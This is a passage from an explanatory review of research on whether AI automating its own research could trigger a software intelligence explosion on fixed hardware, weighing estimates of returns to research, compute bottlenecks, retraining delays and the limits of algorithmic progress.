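Eth and Davidson estimate that a company with enough chips to train a leading model in 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, each writing about ten words a second. Within a few years, they expect, the number would reach many millions. Their argument then has four steps:

1. Once AI can do every task in AI research, its developer can use the chips that trained it to run copies of it as researchers.
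2. These copies do far more research than the human staff did, so software improves faster. Eth and Davidson guess that its efficiency would double every month or two instead of every six months.
3. Better software lets the same chips run more researchers, or more capable ones.
4. If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than new ideas get harder to find, and each doubling takes less time than the last.

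The huge workforce might not appear at once. Eth and Davidson point out that the first system to match human experts might have to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect better software to reduce this thinking time, but if it halved every six months, a system that began a thousand times slower than an expert would take five years to catch up. The first few thousand AI researchers would shorten that wait by an unknown amount.

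Fixed hardware also weakens the fourth step. Historical data suggested an r between 1 and 4, but hardware was growing during that period. This growth allowed more experiments and also larger models, and at each new size researchers could find easy improvements that nobody had looked for. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their best guess for r to between 0.5 and 2.

The lower range covers very different outcomes. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 2, each later doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, and software in the model becomes infinitely good after 3.4 months. If r is 0.5, each later doubling takes twice as long as the last, and the fourth is still unfinished after a year. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion is at least fairly likely, but that nobody can be confident either way.

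### Retraining each new model

A leading model takes about three months to train, but Eth and Davidson expect developers to use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next run. If the first run takes time T and each later run takes k times as long as the one before, with k below 1, the total time will never exceed T/(1 − k), however many runs there are. For a first run of two months, that limit is 20 months if k = 0.9 and 8 months if k = 0.75. But efficiency gains used to shorten runs can't also go into better models. An explosion needs k below 1 and r above 1 at the same time, and Eth and Davidson accept that developers may not achieve both.

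Davidson estimates the delay from retraining in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). On his median assumptions, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining requires a sixth doubling, which developers use to halve the length of a training run, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where the pace would otherwise double each time software doubles, retraining makes acceleration take twice as long.

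His spreadsheet model gives much longer delays. The table shows the number of months from full automation until software in the model becomes infinitely good.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The 20% figure is so much lower because it is based on the assumption that developers gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, so the runs are already short when AI takes over the research. In the spreadsheet, AI takes over suddenly while runs are still long. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs have shortened beforehand, or unless improvements that need no retraining, such as better prompting, turn out to be large.

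Retraining delays the explosion in all these cases but never prevents it. That result depends on developers continuing to shorten the training runs, which Ord doubts they could do indefinitely. Davidson also assumes that a smaller training run can still use all the chips at once.

### The objection from experiments

Machine learning researchers rarely know in advance whether a new architecture or training method will work, so they have to test it, and tests take computing power. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold while the stock of chips stayed the same, each would have a thousandth as much computing power for testing ideas. In his note on compute bottlenecks for Forethought, Davidson calls this the best objection to a software explosion.

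He was responding in particular to *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an article from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It was written by people who had earlier concluded that a software-only explosion was about as likely as not if researchers' effort was the only input. The article argues that research also needs data from experiments, and gives three pieces of evidence that a shortage of this data would matter.

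The first is that, among the software fields they studied, AI has had both the fastest software progress and the fastest growth in computing for experiments, each at three to four times a year. They admit that this can't show how far researchers' effort could replace experiments. They also note that programming libraries and AI coding tools have already automated much research work without any dramatic acceleration. That is evidence about how research tasks depend on each other, and only indirectly about experiments.

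The third piece of evidence is Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate that σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing was 0.7. Epoch AI argues that a value this low in AI research would stop any software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. It concedes that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research and that the evidence is of low quality, but concludes that people should treat a software-only explosion as unlikely by default.

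### How much extra thinking would buy

The ceiling formula that Jones and Tonetti apply to the economy also works for AI research. If thinking and computing start with equal weights, which Davidson assumes, the largest possible speed-up is

2^(−1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A σ of exactly 0.7 makes ρ about −0.43 and the ceiling 5.0. Davidson rounds ρ to −0.4, which makes the ceiling 5.7. The table shows how many times faster software would improve with more AI researchers and the same computers.

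| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

With ten times the labour, the rows are almost the same. With a thousand times, the speed in the top row has almost reached its ceiling, while the speed in the bottom row is more than six times as high and still rising. Davidson has heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and about 100.

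Small differences in σ determine whether an explosion is possible under each definition. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently produced half of AI progress and hardware the other half. With hardware fixed, software would therefore have to improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one. Davidson's own threshold, a hundred-thousandfold gain in effective compute within a year, requires a tenfold speed-up, and ten years of progress in one requires a twentyfold speed-up. Even with unlimited labour and no diminishing returns, those speeds are possible only if σ is above 0.72, 0.77 and 0.81 respectively. The manufacturing figure is too low for all three, though only just too low for the first.

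Davidson says he isn't sure where Epoch AI's claim about a tenfold improvement comes from, since the ceiling limits the speed of progress, not the total amount. The claim follows, at least roughly, if it refers to acceleration. At the start, 1% more labour speeds up research by 0.5%. If ρ is −0.4, then after labour has grown tenfold, another 1% speeds up research by only 0.28%. r falls in the same proportion, to 57% of its original value. So unless r started above about 1.8, progress has stopped accelerating by then. Three of the four central estimates Tadepalli collected are below that. Software would keep improving, but each doubling would take longer than the last.

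### Davidson's replies

Several of Davidson's replies concern the quality of the economic estimates, which usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two. An explosion would multiply AI labour by thousands or millions. Within the observed range, doubling the labour speeds up output by 38% if ρ is −0.4 and by 41% if it is 0, so a small measurement error could make it impossible to tell a ceiling of 5.7 from no ceiling. This is a good reason not to rely on the manufacturing figure, but it doesn't show that the true ceiling is higher, since the formula could be just as wrong in the other direction.

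He also points out that estimates over longer periods give a σ closer to 1. In 2003 Charles Jones suggested that firms which suddenly gain workers lack the equipment to use them well, but later invent methods that suit the new mix of workers and equipment. Davidson argues that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise their research in days or weeks, where an industry would need decades. However, they would also have to test their new research methods on the same scarce computers.

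In an extreme version of this reply, which Davidson credits to Ryan Greenblatt, an unlimited number of AI systems could do an experiment's arithmetic in their own reasoning. Davidson accepts that this is impossible in practice and uses it only to question whether the ceiling is absolute. The argument does not help when hardware is fixed, because AI systems also run on chips and would use far more computing power to work through the arithmetic than the experiment would.

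A more important difference is that economists measure the effect of having more workers, while an explosion would also make the workers smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at the company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. If they assumed that computing power stayed the same, that gain alone exceeds the ceiling of 5.7.

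These are eight people's guesses about a situation none of them has seen, but they suggest how better researchers might get past the ceiling. If intelligence only made each researcher equivalent to several ordinary ones, the ceiling would stay where it was, because the formula would count the gain as extra labour. But if smarter researchers chose better experiments and learned twice as much from each, the effect would be the same as doubling the number of computers, and the ceiling would double.

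Davidson's most direct argument is that the ceilings are too low. A ceiling of 5.7 means that unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers, using all the chips that AI companies have today, would still need about two months to make a year's progress. Davidson finds any ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts those below 30. Such researchers could remove bugs before running anything, stop failing experiments early, speed up every part of the software and learn from much smaller tests, most of which have no close equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

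This reply rests on his own judgement and on conversations with AI researchers, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. Davidson and Houlden cite some evidence for his view. Researchers working on the scenario *AI 2027* interviewed people in the field, who thought that having a tenth of their computing power would slow them down by 40%. Equal weights and a ρ of −0.4 imply a slowdown of 75%. Keeping ρ at −0.4 but lowering the weight on computing to fit the interviewees' estimate raises the ceiling to about 115. The equal weights therefore matter as much as the borrowed σ. But the interviewees' estimate is also a guess, and it concerns a much smaller shortage than an explosion would create.

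Davidson's last reply is his "strongest link" argument, that one workable route to better AI is enough. Fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding generally use less computing power than training a new model. Eth and Davidson also suggest that AI researchers might abandon machine learning and design intelligent systems by hand. For decades, methods that relied on more computing have usually beaten methods that relied on human insight. Eth and Davidson reply that computing power grew much faster than the number of researchers in that period, and that during an explosion the number of researchers would grow faster than computing power.

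Having several ways to improve AI software helps only if at least one of them can produce enough progress. Davidson and Houlden accept that fine-tuning and scaffolding may bring steeply diminishing returns while the underlying model stays the same. All the methods also need some testing, so a shortage of computing power could slow them all.

### Small experiments and near-frontier ones

The formula holds computing power fixed, but Davidson argues that the relevant input is the number of experiments researchers can run, which rises as software improves. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. If the number of experiments grew as quickly as the AI workforce, neither input would be scarce, and even a low σ would not impose a ceiling.

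Davidson then gives the sceptic's answer, which is that researchers may learn little about the best models from experiments on much weaker ones. The experiments that matter may be near-frontier ones, which are close in size to the largest training runs and might each use, say, 1% of a company's computing power. At that size, a company can run about 100 at a time, however efficient its software is.

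If software became a thousand times more efficient, a company with fixed computing power could run a thousand times as many experiments on models of a fixed ability, but no more experiments on models near the frontier. If the size of useful experiments had to grow only as fast as the square root of the largest training run, it could run about 32 times as many. The strength of the bottleneck therefore depends on how large an experiment has to be for its results to carry over to the best models.

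Davidson's first reply is that researchers may be able to extrapolate from small experiments. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But it is easier to predict how well a known design will work at a larger size than to predict which of several new designs will work best. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discuss two breakthroughs whose benefits appear only at large scale, the transformer (the architecture behind modern language models) and mixture of experts (in which each input uses only part of the network). AI researchers limited to small experiments might have tried both and dropped them.

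Second, Davidson argues that the sceptic's answer "proves too much". Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson says it did not.

That is strong evidence against the claim that progress requires more and more near-frontier experiments, but weaker evidence that an explosion could happen without them. The number of researchers grew rapidly over the same decade, and they kept getting new sizes of model to improve as hardware grew, which may be why algorithms kept improving at the same pace. An explosion would need algorithms to improve several times faster, and then faster still. Whitfill and Wu later compared both versions of the bottleneck using data from AI companies.

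### A high speed without acceleration

After weighing his replies, Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He argues that bottlenecks in that range would make little difference early in an explosion and might stop it only after several orders of magnitude of progress. The table above partly supports him. With ten times the labour, research goes 2.8 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 3.2 times as fast if it is 0. But with a thousand times the labour, research is already three times as fast at 0 as at −0.2.

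His conclusion is less secure about whether progress would accelerate than about how fast it would be. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which is 900 times the labour. Their median r is 1.2, and they assume that ρ is 0. If ρ were −0.2, then after the 900-fold increase another 1% of labour would speed up research by only 0.2%, not 0.5%. That would lower r to about 0.5, and each doubling of software would take about 9% longer than the one before. This calculation partly double-counts the effect of fixed computing power, because they had already reduced r by a quarter to allow for it, but undoing that reduction raises r only to about 0.65.

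So even a weak bottleneck could prevent acceleration from the start, although research would still go several times faster than it did with human staff. A higher r would allow acceleration despite the bottleneck. If r were 3 with ρ at 0, it would still be about 1.2 with ρ at −0.2. The shortage would also ease if experiments needed less computing power as the software improved.

Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software progress passes his hundred-thousandfold threshold despite compute bottlenecks. The remaining 60–90% includes outcomes that most people would find alarming, such as a ten-thousandfold gain in a year. He calls the numbers very tentative and says it is hard to know whether he really disagrees with Epoch AI, since an event with a 30% chance is still unlikely.

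### How fast it might go

Davidson and Houlden published their simulations in August 2025. They ran their growth model many times, drawing four uncertain numbers at random on each run:

- how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research (2 to 32 times, with a median of 8)
- r (0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2)
- how far software is from its ultimate limits (6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates)
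- how much faster research goes when the number of AI researchers doubles (about 11% to 52%, with a median of 23%)

The table shows the unrounded share of runs in which software alone produced a given amount of progress within a year or within four months.

| Progress at recent rates | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

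For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

AI could make three years of progress in one year with little acceleration after the initial jump in speed. If AI made software improve eight times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, a year would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of AI progress overall. At the median values, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before, so most of the speed in a typical run comes from the initial jump. Making ten years of progress in one year usually requires more acceleration, since even the largest initial jump considered, 32 times, would have to last for most of the year.

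The evidence for the initial jump is thin. Five AI researchers estimated the total effect directly, and their answers implied that software would improve about 10 times as fast. When they estimated each source of the gain separately, their answers implied 28 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious.

They also tried two variations. Adding retraining time changed the yearly figures by no more than about two percentage points. Letting AI speed up research gradually before full automation raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32%, probably because that version starts with a higher r and more room for improvement. Neither variation tests the assumption that σ is 1. A ceiling of 5.7 would limit software to less than three years of AI progress in a year, which would reduce the 57% chance to zero.

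### How far software could improve

Software can't improve forever on fixed hardware. To estimate how much further it could improve, Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning, then ask how much better computers could learn than humans do.

They estimate that a human brain does about 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime. As a rough guess, the first AI able to automate all AI research might take 10²⁸ operations to train. Matching human efficiency would then be a ten-thousandfold improvement, though they allow for anything from a hundredfold to a millionfold. They then list ways AI training might become more efficient than human learning.

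| Source of improvement | Guess at the gain |
|---|---|
| Learning from much more data than a human lifetime provides | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending more of the time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best features of different human brains | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
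| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the guesses gives a gain of between about 7,000 and 10¹⁴ times. Davidson and Houlden suspect they have counted some improvements twice, so they lower the top figure to 10¹⁰. Including the gain from catching up to human efficiency, software could become between a million and 10¹⁶ times more efficient. They acknowledge that even the low end is far beyond the largest gain they could find, a roughly hundredfold reduction over three years in the computing needed to match GPT-2.

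The largest item in the table relies on the Chinchilla scaling rule, which came from experiments with language models. According to this rule, developers make the best use of their computing power by training a model on about 20 pieces of data per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). The human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections. If a person takes in one piece of data a second, they receive about 10⁹ pieces in 30 years, or one for every 100,000 connections. At that speed, a brain of this size would need more than 60 million years to reach the Chinchilla ratio. The rule implies that a much smaller brain with much more experience could do equally well with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

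Tillman doubts this estimate. In the podcast from Forethought, the ideal brain under the Chinchilla rule is the size of a honeybee's and learns for a million years. So small a brain seems unlikely to hold everything a human expert knows, however long it had to learn. Davidson and Houlden themselves say that brains may follow a completely different rule.

Removing the item altogether would lower the estimated gain over human learning to between about 700 and 10⁹ times. The top of that range is only ten times lower than the figure they adopted, because they had already made a large cut.

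The distance to the limits also affects how long progress accelerates, because Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches them. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 and acceleration ends once software has covered a sixth of the distance, measured in orders of magnitude. That is a gain of about 70-fold if the limits are 11 orders of magnitude away, their median estimate, or about 46-fold if they are 10 orders away. Davidson and Houlden say that r might fall much sooner, or hardly at all until software is close to its limits.

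## Whether research labour can replace computing power: evidence since 2025

Davidson and Epoch AI argued about σ using manufacturing figures because nobody had estimated it for AI research. Whitfill and Wu published a first attempt at an estimate in August 2025, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They also worked out what a software-only explosion would require at each value of σ.

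### What an explosion requires

Their model is a version of the economists' research equation, with λ for duplicated work and β for how quickly ideas get harder to find. Research effort combines thinking with research compute, and γ is the weight on compute. Once AI can do all the research, thinking grows in proportion to A, the level of the software, while research compute stays fixed. The last column of the table gives the long-run exponent p in the growth equation dA/dt = A^p for an example where λ is 1, β is 0.4, and thinking and compute have equal weights.

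| σ | An explosion needs | p in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ greater than β | 1.6 |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ)λ greater than β | 1.1 |
| Below 1 | β below zero | 0.6 |

In the bottom row, thinking becomes so plentiful that the fixed supply of compute alone determines research effort, which levels off. Growth can then keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. But if that were true, a fixed team of human researchers with fixed computers could produce an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, and the long decline in research productivity across many industries is evidence against it.

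The condition describes the long run. If σ were only slightly below 1, software could improve many times over before compute limited further progress. The condition also leaves out Davidson's point that better software can reduce the compute that experiments need.

### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024, with 27 company-years of data. They assumed that each company buys the cheapest mix of staff and research compute that will do the job. It follows that

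ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant

Suppose wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute. If σ is 0, a company keeps the same amount of compute per employee. If σ is 1, it uses ten times as much, and if σ is 2.58, about 380 times as much. A regression of compute per employee on relative prices therefore gives an estimate of σ.

In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which they assumed was proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. They did this by adding training compute to the regression as a control. The table shows both estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

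| Data | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| A different measure of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

The two main estimates of σ lead to opposite conclusions. If σ is 2.58, research labour could replace compute so easily that a compute shortage would not prevent an intelligence explosion. The other estimate, −0.10, is impossible in the model because σ cannot be negative, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra research labour would achieve nothing without more experiments.

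The estimates differ because compute became much cheaper, but the amount needed for the largest models grew faster than its price fell. If the price of compute fell to a tenth and a leading model needed a thousand times as much of it, an experiment at that size would cost a hundred times more. Over the decade, the share of research spending that went on wages fell. Measured by the price of compute, companies were shifting their spending towards something that had become cheaper, as they would if it could replace staff. Measured by the cost of an experiment at the size of a leading model, they were spending more on something that had become more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

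The second estimate has a serious flaw. Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year. The left-hand side of the regression is then

ln(research compute per employee) = ln(training compute) − ln 3 − ln(employees)

Training compute therefore appears on both sides, and relative prices can explain only changes in the number of employees. The −0.10 is meant to measure how easily labour replaces experiments, but the assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

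They also argue that adding training compute to a correct model should not have changed σ, so there is reason to doubt the first estimate. But their figure for training compute is research compute multiplied by three, so controlling for it could change σ even if the first model were correct. The test would be fair if they had measured research compute separately.

The first estimate uses headcounts that include staff who do no research, and many of its wages are guesses from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu say all their checks give similar results, but a different measure of compute prices lowers σ to 0.89, below the threshold. With equal weights, that value would limit the speed-up from unlimited labour to about 325 times. This limit would rule out an explosion in the long run but would hardly matter for several years' worth of progress.

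Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings "inconclusive" in a 2026 paper. These findings therefore give no good reason to change one's earlier view of σ by much.

### How AI companies divide their computing power

The one-third figure came from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to final training runs and about 90% to other work. That is about nine units of research compute for every unit of training compute, 27 times the ratio that Whitfill and Wu used.

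The two figures may differ only because they define experimental training differently. You counts as experimental any training that did not directly affect a public product, which would include a large run for a model that OpenAI never released. A change in the ratio over the decade could distort both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, but a stable ratio would not, whatever its level, because it would affect only the constant in the regression.

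Cunningham and colleagues report similar splits for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, an open family of language models. Companies evidently think experiments are worth a lot of money. Postponing final training runs would do little to relieve a shortage, because moving their 10% share to experiments would expand them by only about 11%. But the split doesn't show how much companies could learn from the same experiments with better researchers.

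Spending gives a rough idea of the weight on compute, because in a competitive market each input's share of spending measures how much it contributes. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on compute and one third on researchers. With those weights, if σ is 1, r has to be above 3 for an explosion on fixed hardware, and none of their central estimates of r is that high. If ρ is −0.4, raising the weight on compute from a half to two thirds lowers the ceiling on speed from 5.7 to 2.8.

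These shares describe what human staff contribute at today's ratio of labour to compute. They would be misleading if AI researchers were much better than people at choosing experiments.

### Algorithms that pay off at large scale

Fixed hardware might also limit progress even if researchers had enough compute to test all their ideas, because some algorithms bring large gains only in large models. If past progress came mainly from such algorithms, it may have depended on growth in compute.

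An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. They took a small modern language model, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Most improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

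Together, all the tested changes made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold improvement. Even with published estimates for improvements that couldn't be tested, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The designs were the same in both comparisons, so the transformer's larger advantage at the higher level came from scale alone.

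They extended these curves to the amount of compute that developers typically used for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352-fold gain, and adopting the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and training data gave a further 3.7-fold gain. Smaller improvements brought the total to 3,360-fold, with the first two changes accounting for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The earlier estimate was about 6.5 times larger.

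The factor of 352 is an extrapolation from transformers with at most 29 million parameters, far smaller than leading models. Small errors in the slopes of the curves would change it considerably, and Gundlach and colleagues say that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. They did not test changes to the training data or anything invented after 2023. But the widening gap in their measurements is good evidence that some gains depend on scale.

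The choice of baseline also affects what counts as algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models that share the same design but are trained on more compute each year. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers because they are always twice as efficient. Estimates of r that rely on an old baseline may therefore count the same invention again each time someone uses it with more compute.

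The correction could be large. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at a small fixed scale, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the same period. That is 4.3 doublings, compared with 11.7 for the 3,360-fold gain. Reducing Ho and Whitfill's central r for language models in the same proportion would lower it from 1.89 to about 0.7.

### A toy model of progress on fixed hardware

Researchers usually infer algorithmic progress instead of measuring it directly. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, they assume that capability C equals A × T, where T is training compute, and calculate the level of algorithms A as C/T. Suppose instead that algorithms help only as far as there is enough compute to use them:

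C = min(A, T) × T

The table compares the two formulas. A triples every year. T also triples for two years, and then stops growing.

| Year | A | T | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 81 |
| 3 | 27 | 9 | 243 | 81 |
| 4 | 81 | 9 | 729 | 81 |

The formulas agree exactly while compute is growing, so data from those years can't distinguish them. Once compute stops growing, progress continues under the first formula but stops under the second, however good the algorithms become. Under the second formula, faster research would not help because further progress requires a larger training run.

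One reply is that researchers looked for algorithms suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. The training compute of notable models was increasing about fourfold a year, so an idea that worked well on the next generation of machines was worth more than one that saved compute on existing machines. If hardware were fixed, researchers would have reason to look for different ideas, and the second formula leaves this out. The reply is reasonable, but past data can't show how many such ideas exist, because researchers had less reason to look for them.

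The toy model also starts with A equal to T, so algorithms have no room to improve once compute stops growing. If T were 1,000 and A only 10, algorithms could still improve a hundredfold before progress stalled. An AI company that could buy no more chips would still have an enormous stock of them, and might not yet have found the algorithms that make the best use of it. If developers in 2012 had already had the computers of 2023, they would have gained the factor of 352 as soon as they switched to transformers.

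Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* therefore says that such algorithms can be part of a plausible argument for or against a software-only explosion, depending on one's other assumptions. But they weaken any forecast that simply extends past software progress into a period of fixed hardware.

### How much compute it takes to find a new algorithm

Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the most important algorithms that help only at large scale also took a lot of compute to discover, though others of this kind might take little. He and colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab sorted past advances into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a lot of compute, using published work and tests with a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

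Three advances that help at any scale together made training about 3.5 times more efficient. Josephson puts the gain from advances that need large scale at 10 to 50 times or more, and suggests that they account for perhaps 99% of the total historical effect. He doesn't show how he reached 99%. Efficiency gains multiply, so it makes sense to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where gains of 3.5 times and 10 to 50 times would mean that the advances needing large scale account for 65% to 76% of the total. Josephson also notes that nearly all the advances he found in that group were the transformer and designs based on it, so the evidence comes largely from one invention.

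Josephson also discusses DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained while American export controls limited its access to advanced chips. The final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million, on more powerful chips. This supports the reply that a shortage of compute leads researchers to look for savings. But he adds that DeepSeek's most effective improvements work best at scale, and even this run was much larger than a small experiment.

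In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used in the initial training of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each, he estimated how much computing the original paper's experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

The transformer took little computing power to test. All the experiments in the original 2017 paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on one machine with eight chips. An H100 running at full speed could do that much computing in about 11 hours. The transformer's inventors could see its promise at this small scale, although Josephson is right that its full benefits needed a large one. Gundlach and colleagues also measured a clear advantage over LSTMs in tiny models, though later refinements contributed to it. AI researchers limited to small experiments might therefore still have noticed the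 transformer.

The Chinchilla rule better illustrates how small experiments can mislead. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published an earlier rule, under which developers should put more of their extra compute into larger models and less into extra data. Gundlach and colleagues explain that Kaplan's group got the relationship wrong partly because their models were small. The two rules work about equally well at the sizes Kaplan's group tested, but the difference in performance grows in larger models. Researchers who could run only small experiments might have kept using the wrong rule.

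Barnett also asked which innovations researchers could have developed under either of two limits on compute, the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 or eight H100 GPUs. Each limit would have allowed about half of the 36 innovations. Nine of them needed hardly any compute because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, though some of these needed many chips working together. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

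That conclusion gives every innovation the same weight. If a few innovations bring most of the gains, as Gundlach and colleagues find, losing half of the list might remove almost none of the gains or almost all of them. Barnett also leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and unpublished work inside companies such as OpenAI. On the other hand, the researchers he studied had plenty of compute. He expects that with less of it, they would have run smaller experiments, stopped unpromising ones sooner and looked for ideas that took less compute to test.

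The trend over time is a bigger problem for the idea of an explosion on fixed hardware. Barnett finds that the computing used to develop each innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed hardly any. If that continued, a typical innovation would take 10²⁴ operations by 2028, which a cluster of 100,000 H100s working at 40% of full speed could do in about seven hours. If the requirement kept growing at the same rate with each further year's worth of progress, then after ten more years' worth, one innovation would occupy the cluster for more than eight years.

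But the trend may reflect how much computing power researchers had rather than how much they needed. Barnett finds that researchers with more powerful hardware also used more computing in total, as one would expect if people use whatever computing power is available.

Davidson had argued that algorithms kept improving even though researchers could run fewer near-frontier experiments. Josephson replies that leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which would have been enormous a few years ago. He thinks experiments of this intermediate size are probably large enough to identify promising ideas that need scale. If hardware were fixed, these experiments would stop growing, so past progress can't show how long they would remain large enough.

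### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think that further analysis of historical data has little left to offer, and propose three kinds of experiment:

- Train models with different combinations of algorithms and data, to find out how much of what looks like better software is really better data.
- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets, and compare how much they improve the software.
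- Test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

The second experiment would measure the effect of a compute shortage most directly. Assigning budgets at random would remove a problem in Whitfill and Wu's data, where companies chose their own mix of staff and compute for reasons outsiders cannot fully observe. The third would help establish whether the relevant input is raw compute or near-frontier experiments, but only a few companies could afford to run it at full size, as Ho and Whitfill acknowledge.

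Gundlach and colleagues carried out part of the third proposal by comparing designs across a range of sizes, all of them small. Randomised budgets were still only a proposal in September 2026, when Cunningham and colleagues listed the data they would most like to have. Their list included trials in which companies would give teams random amounts of labour and compute. They noted that these would be expensive, and suggested using AI systems in place of some of the human staff. In a Forethought podcast released in November 2026, Davidson and Tillman discussed why the data that would settle these questions is inside AI companies, and the case for making it public.

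Cunningham and colleagues' cheapest suggestion is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help to establish the weights on labour and compute but would provide little information about σ, because a doubling has almost the same effect whether or not there is a ceiling.

A trial would have to change compute by much more. With a hundredth of its usual compute, a team would progress at 10% of its normal speed if ρ were 0, but at only 4% if ρ were −0.4.

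## Data, chips, electricity, money and the outside world as limits (2024 to 2026)

Knowing σ exactly would tell us how well AI researchers could cope with a shortage of computing power, but they might run short of something else first. Language models get much of their knowledge from text and code that people wrote over decades, and AI can't produce more of that by thinking faster. An explosion lasting more than a few months would also depend on chip factories, power stations and investors.

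### Why synthetic data works best where answers can be checked

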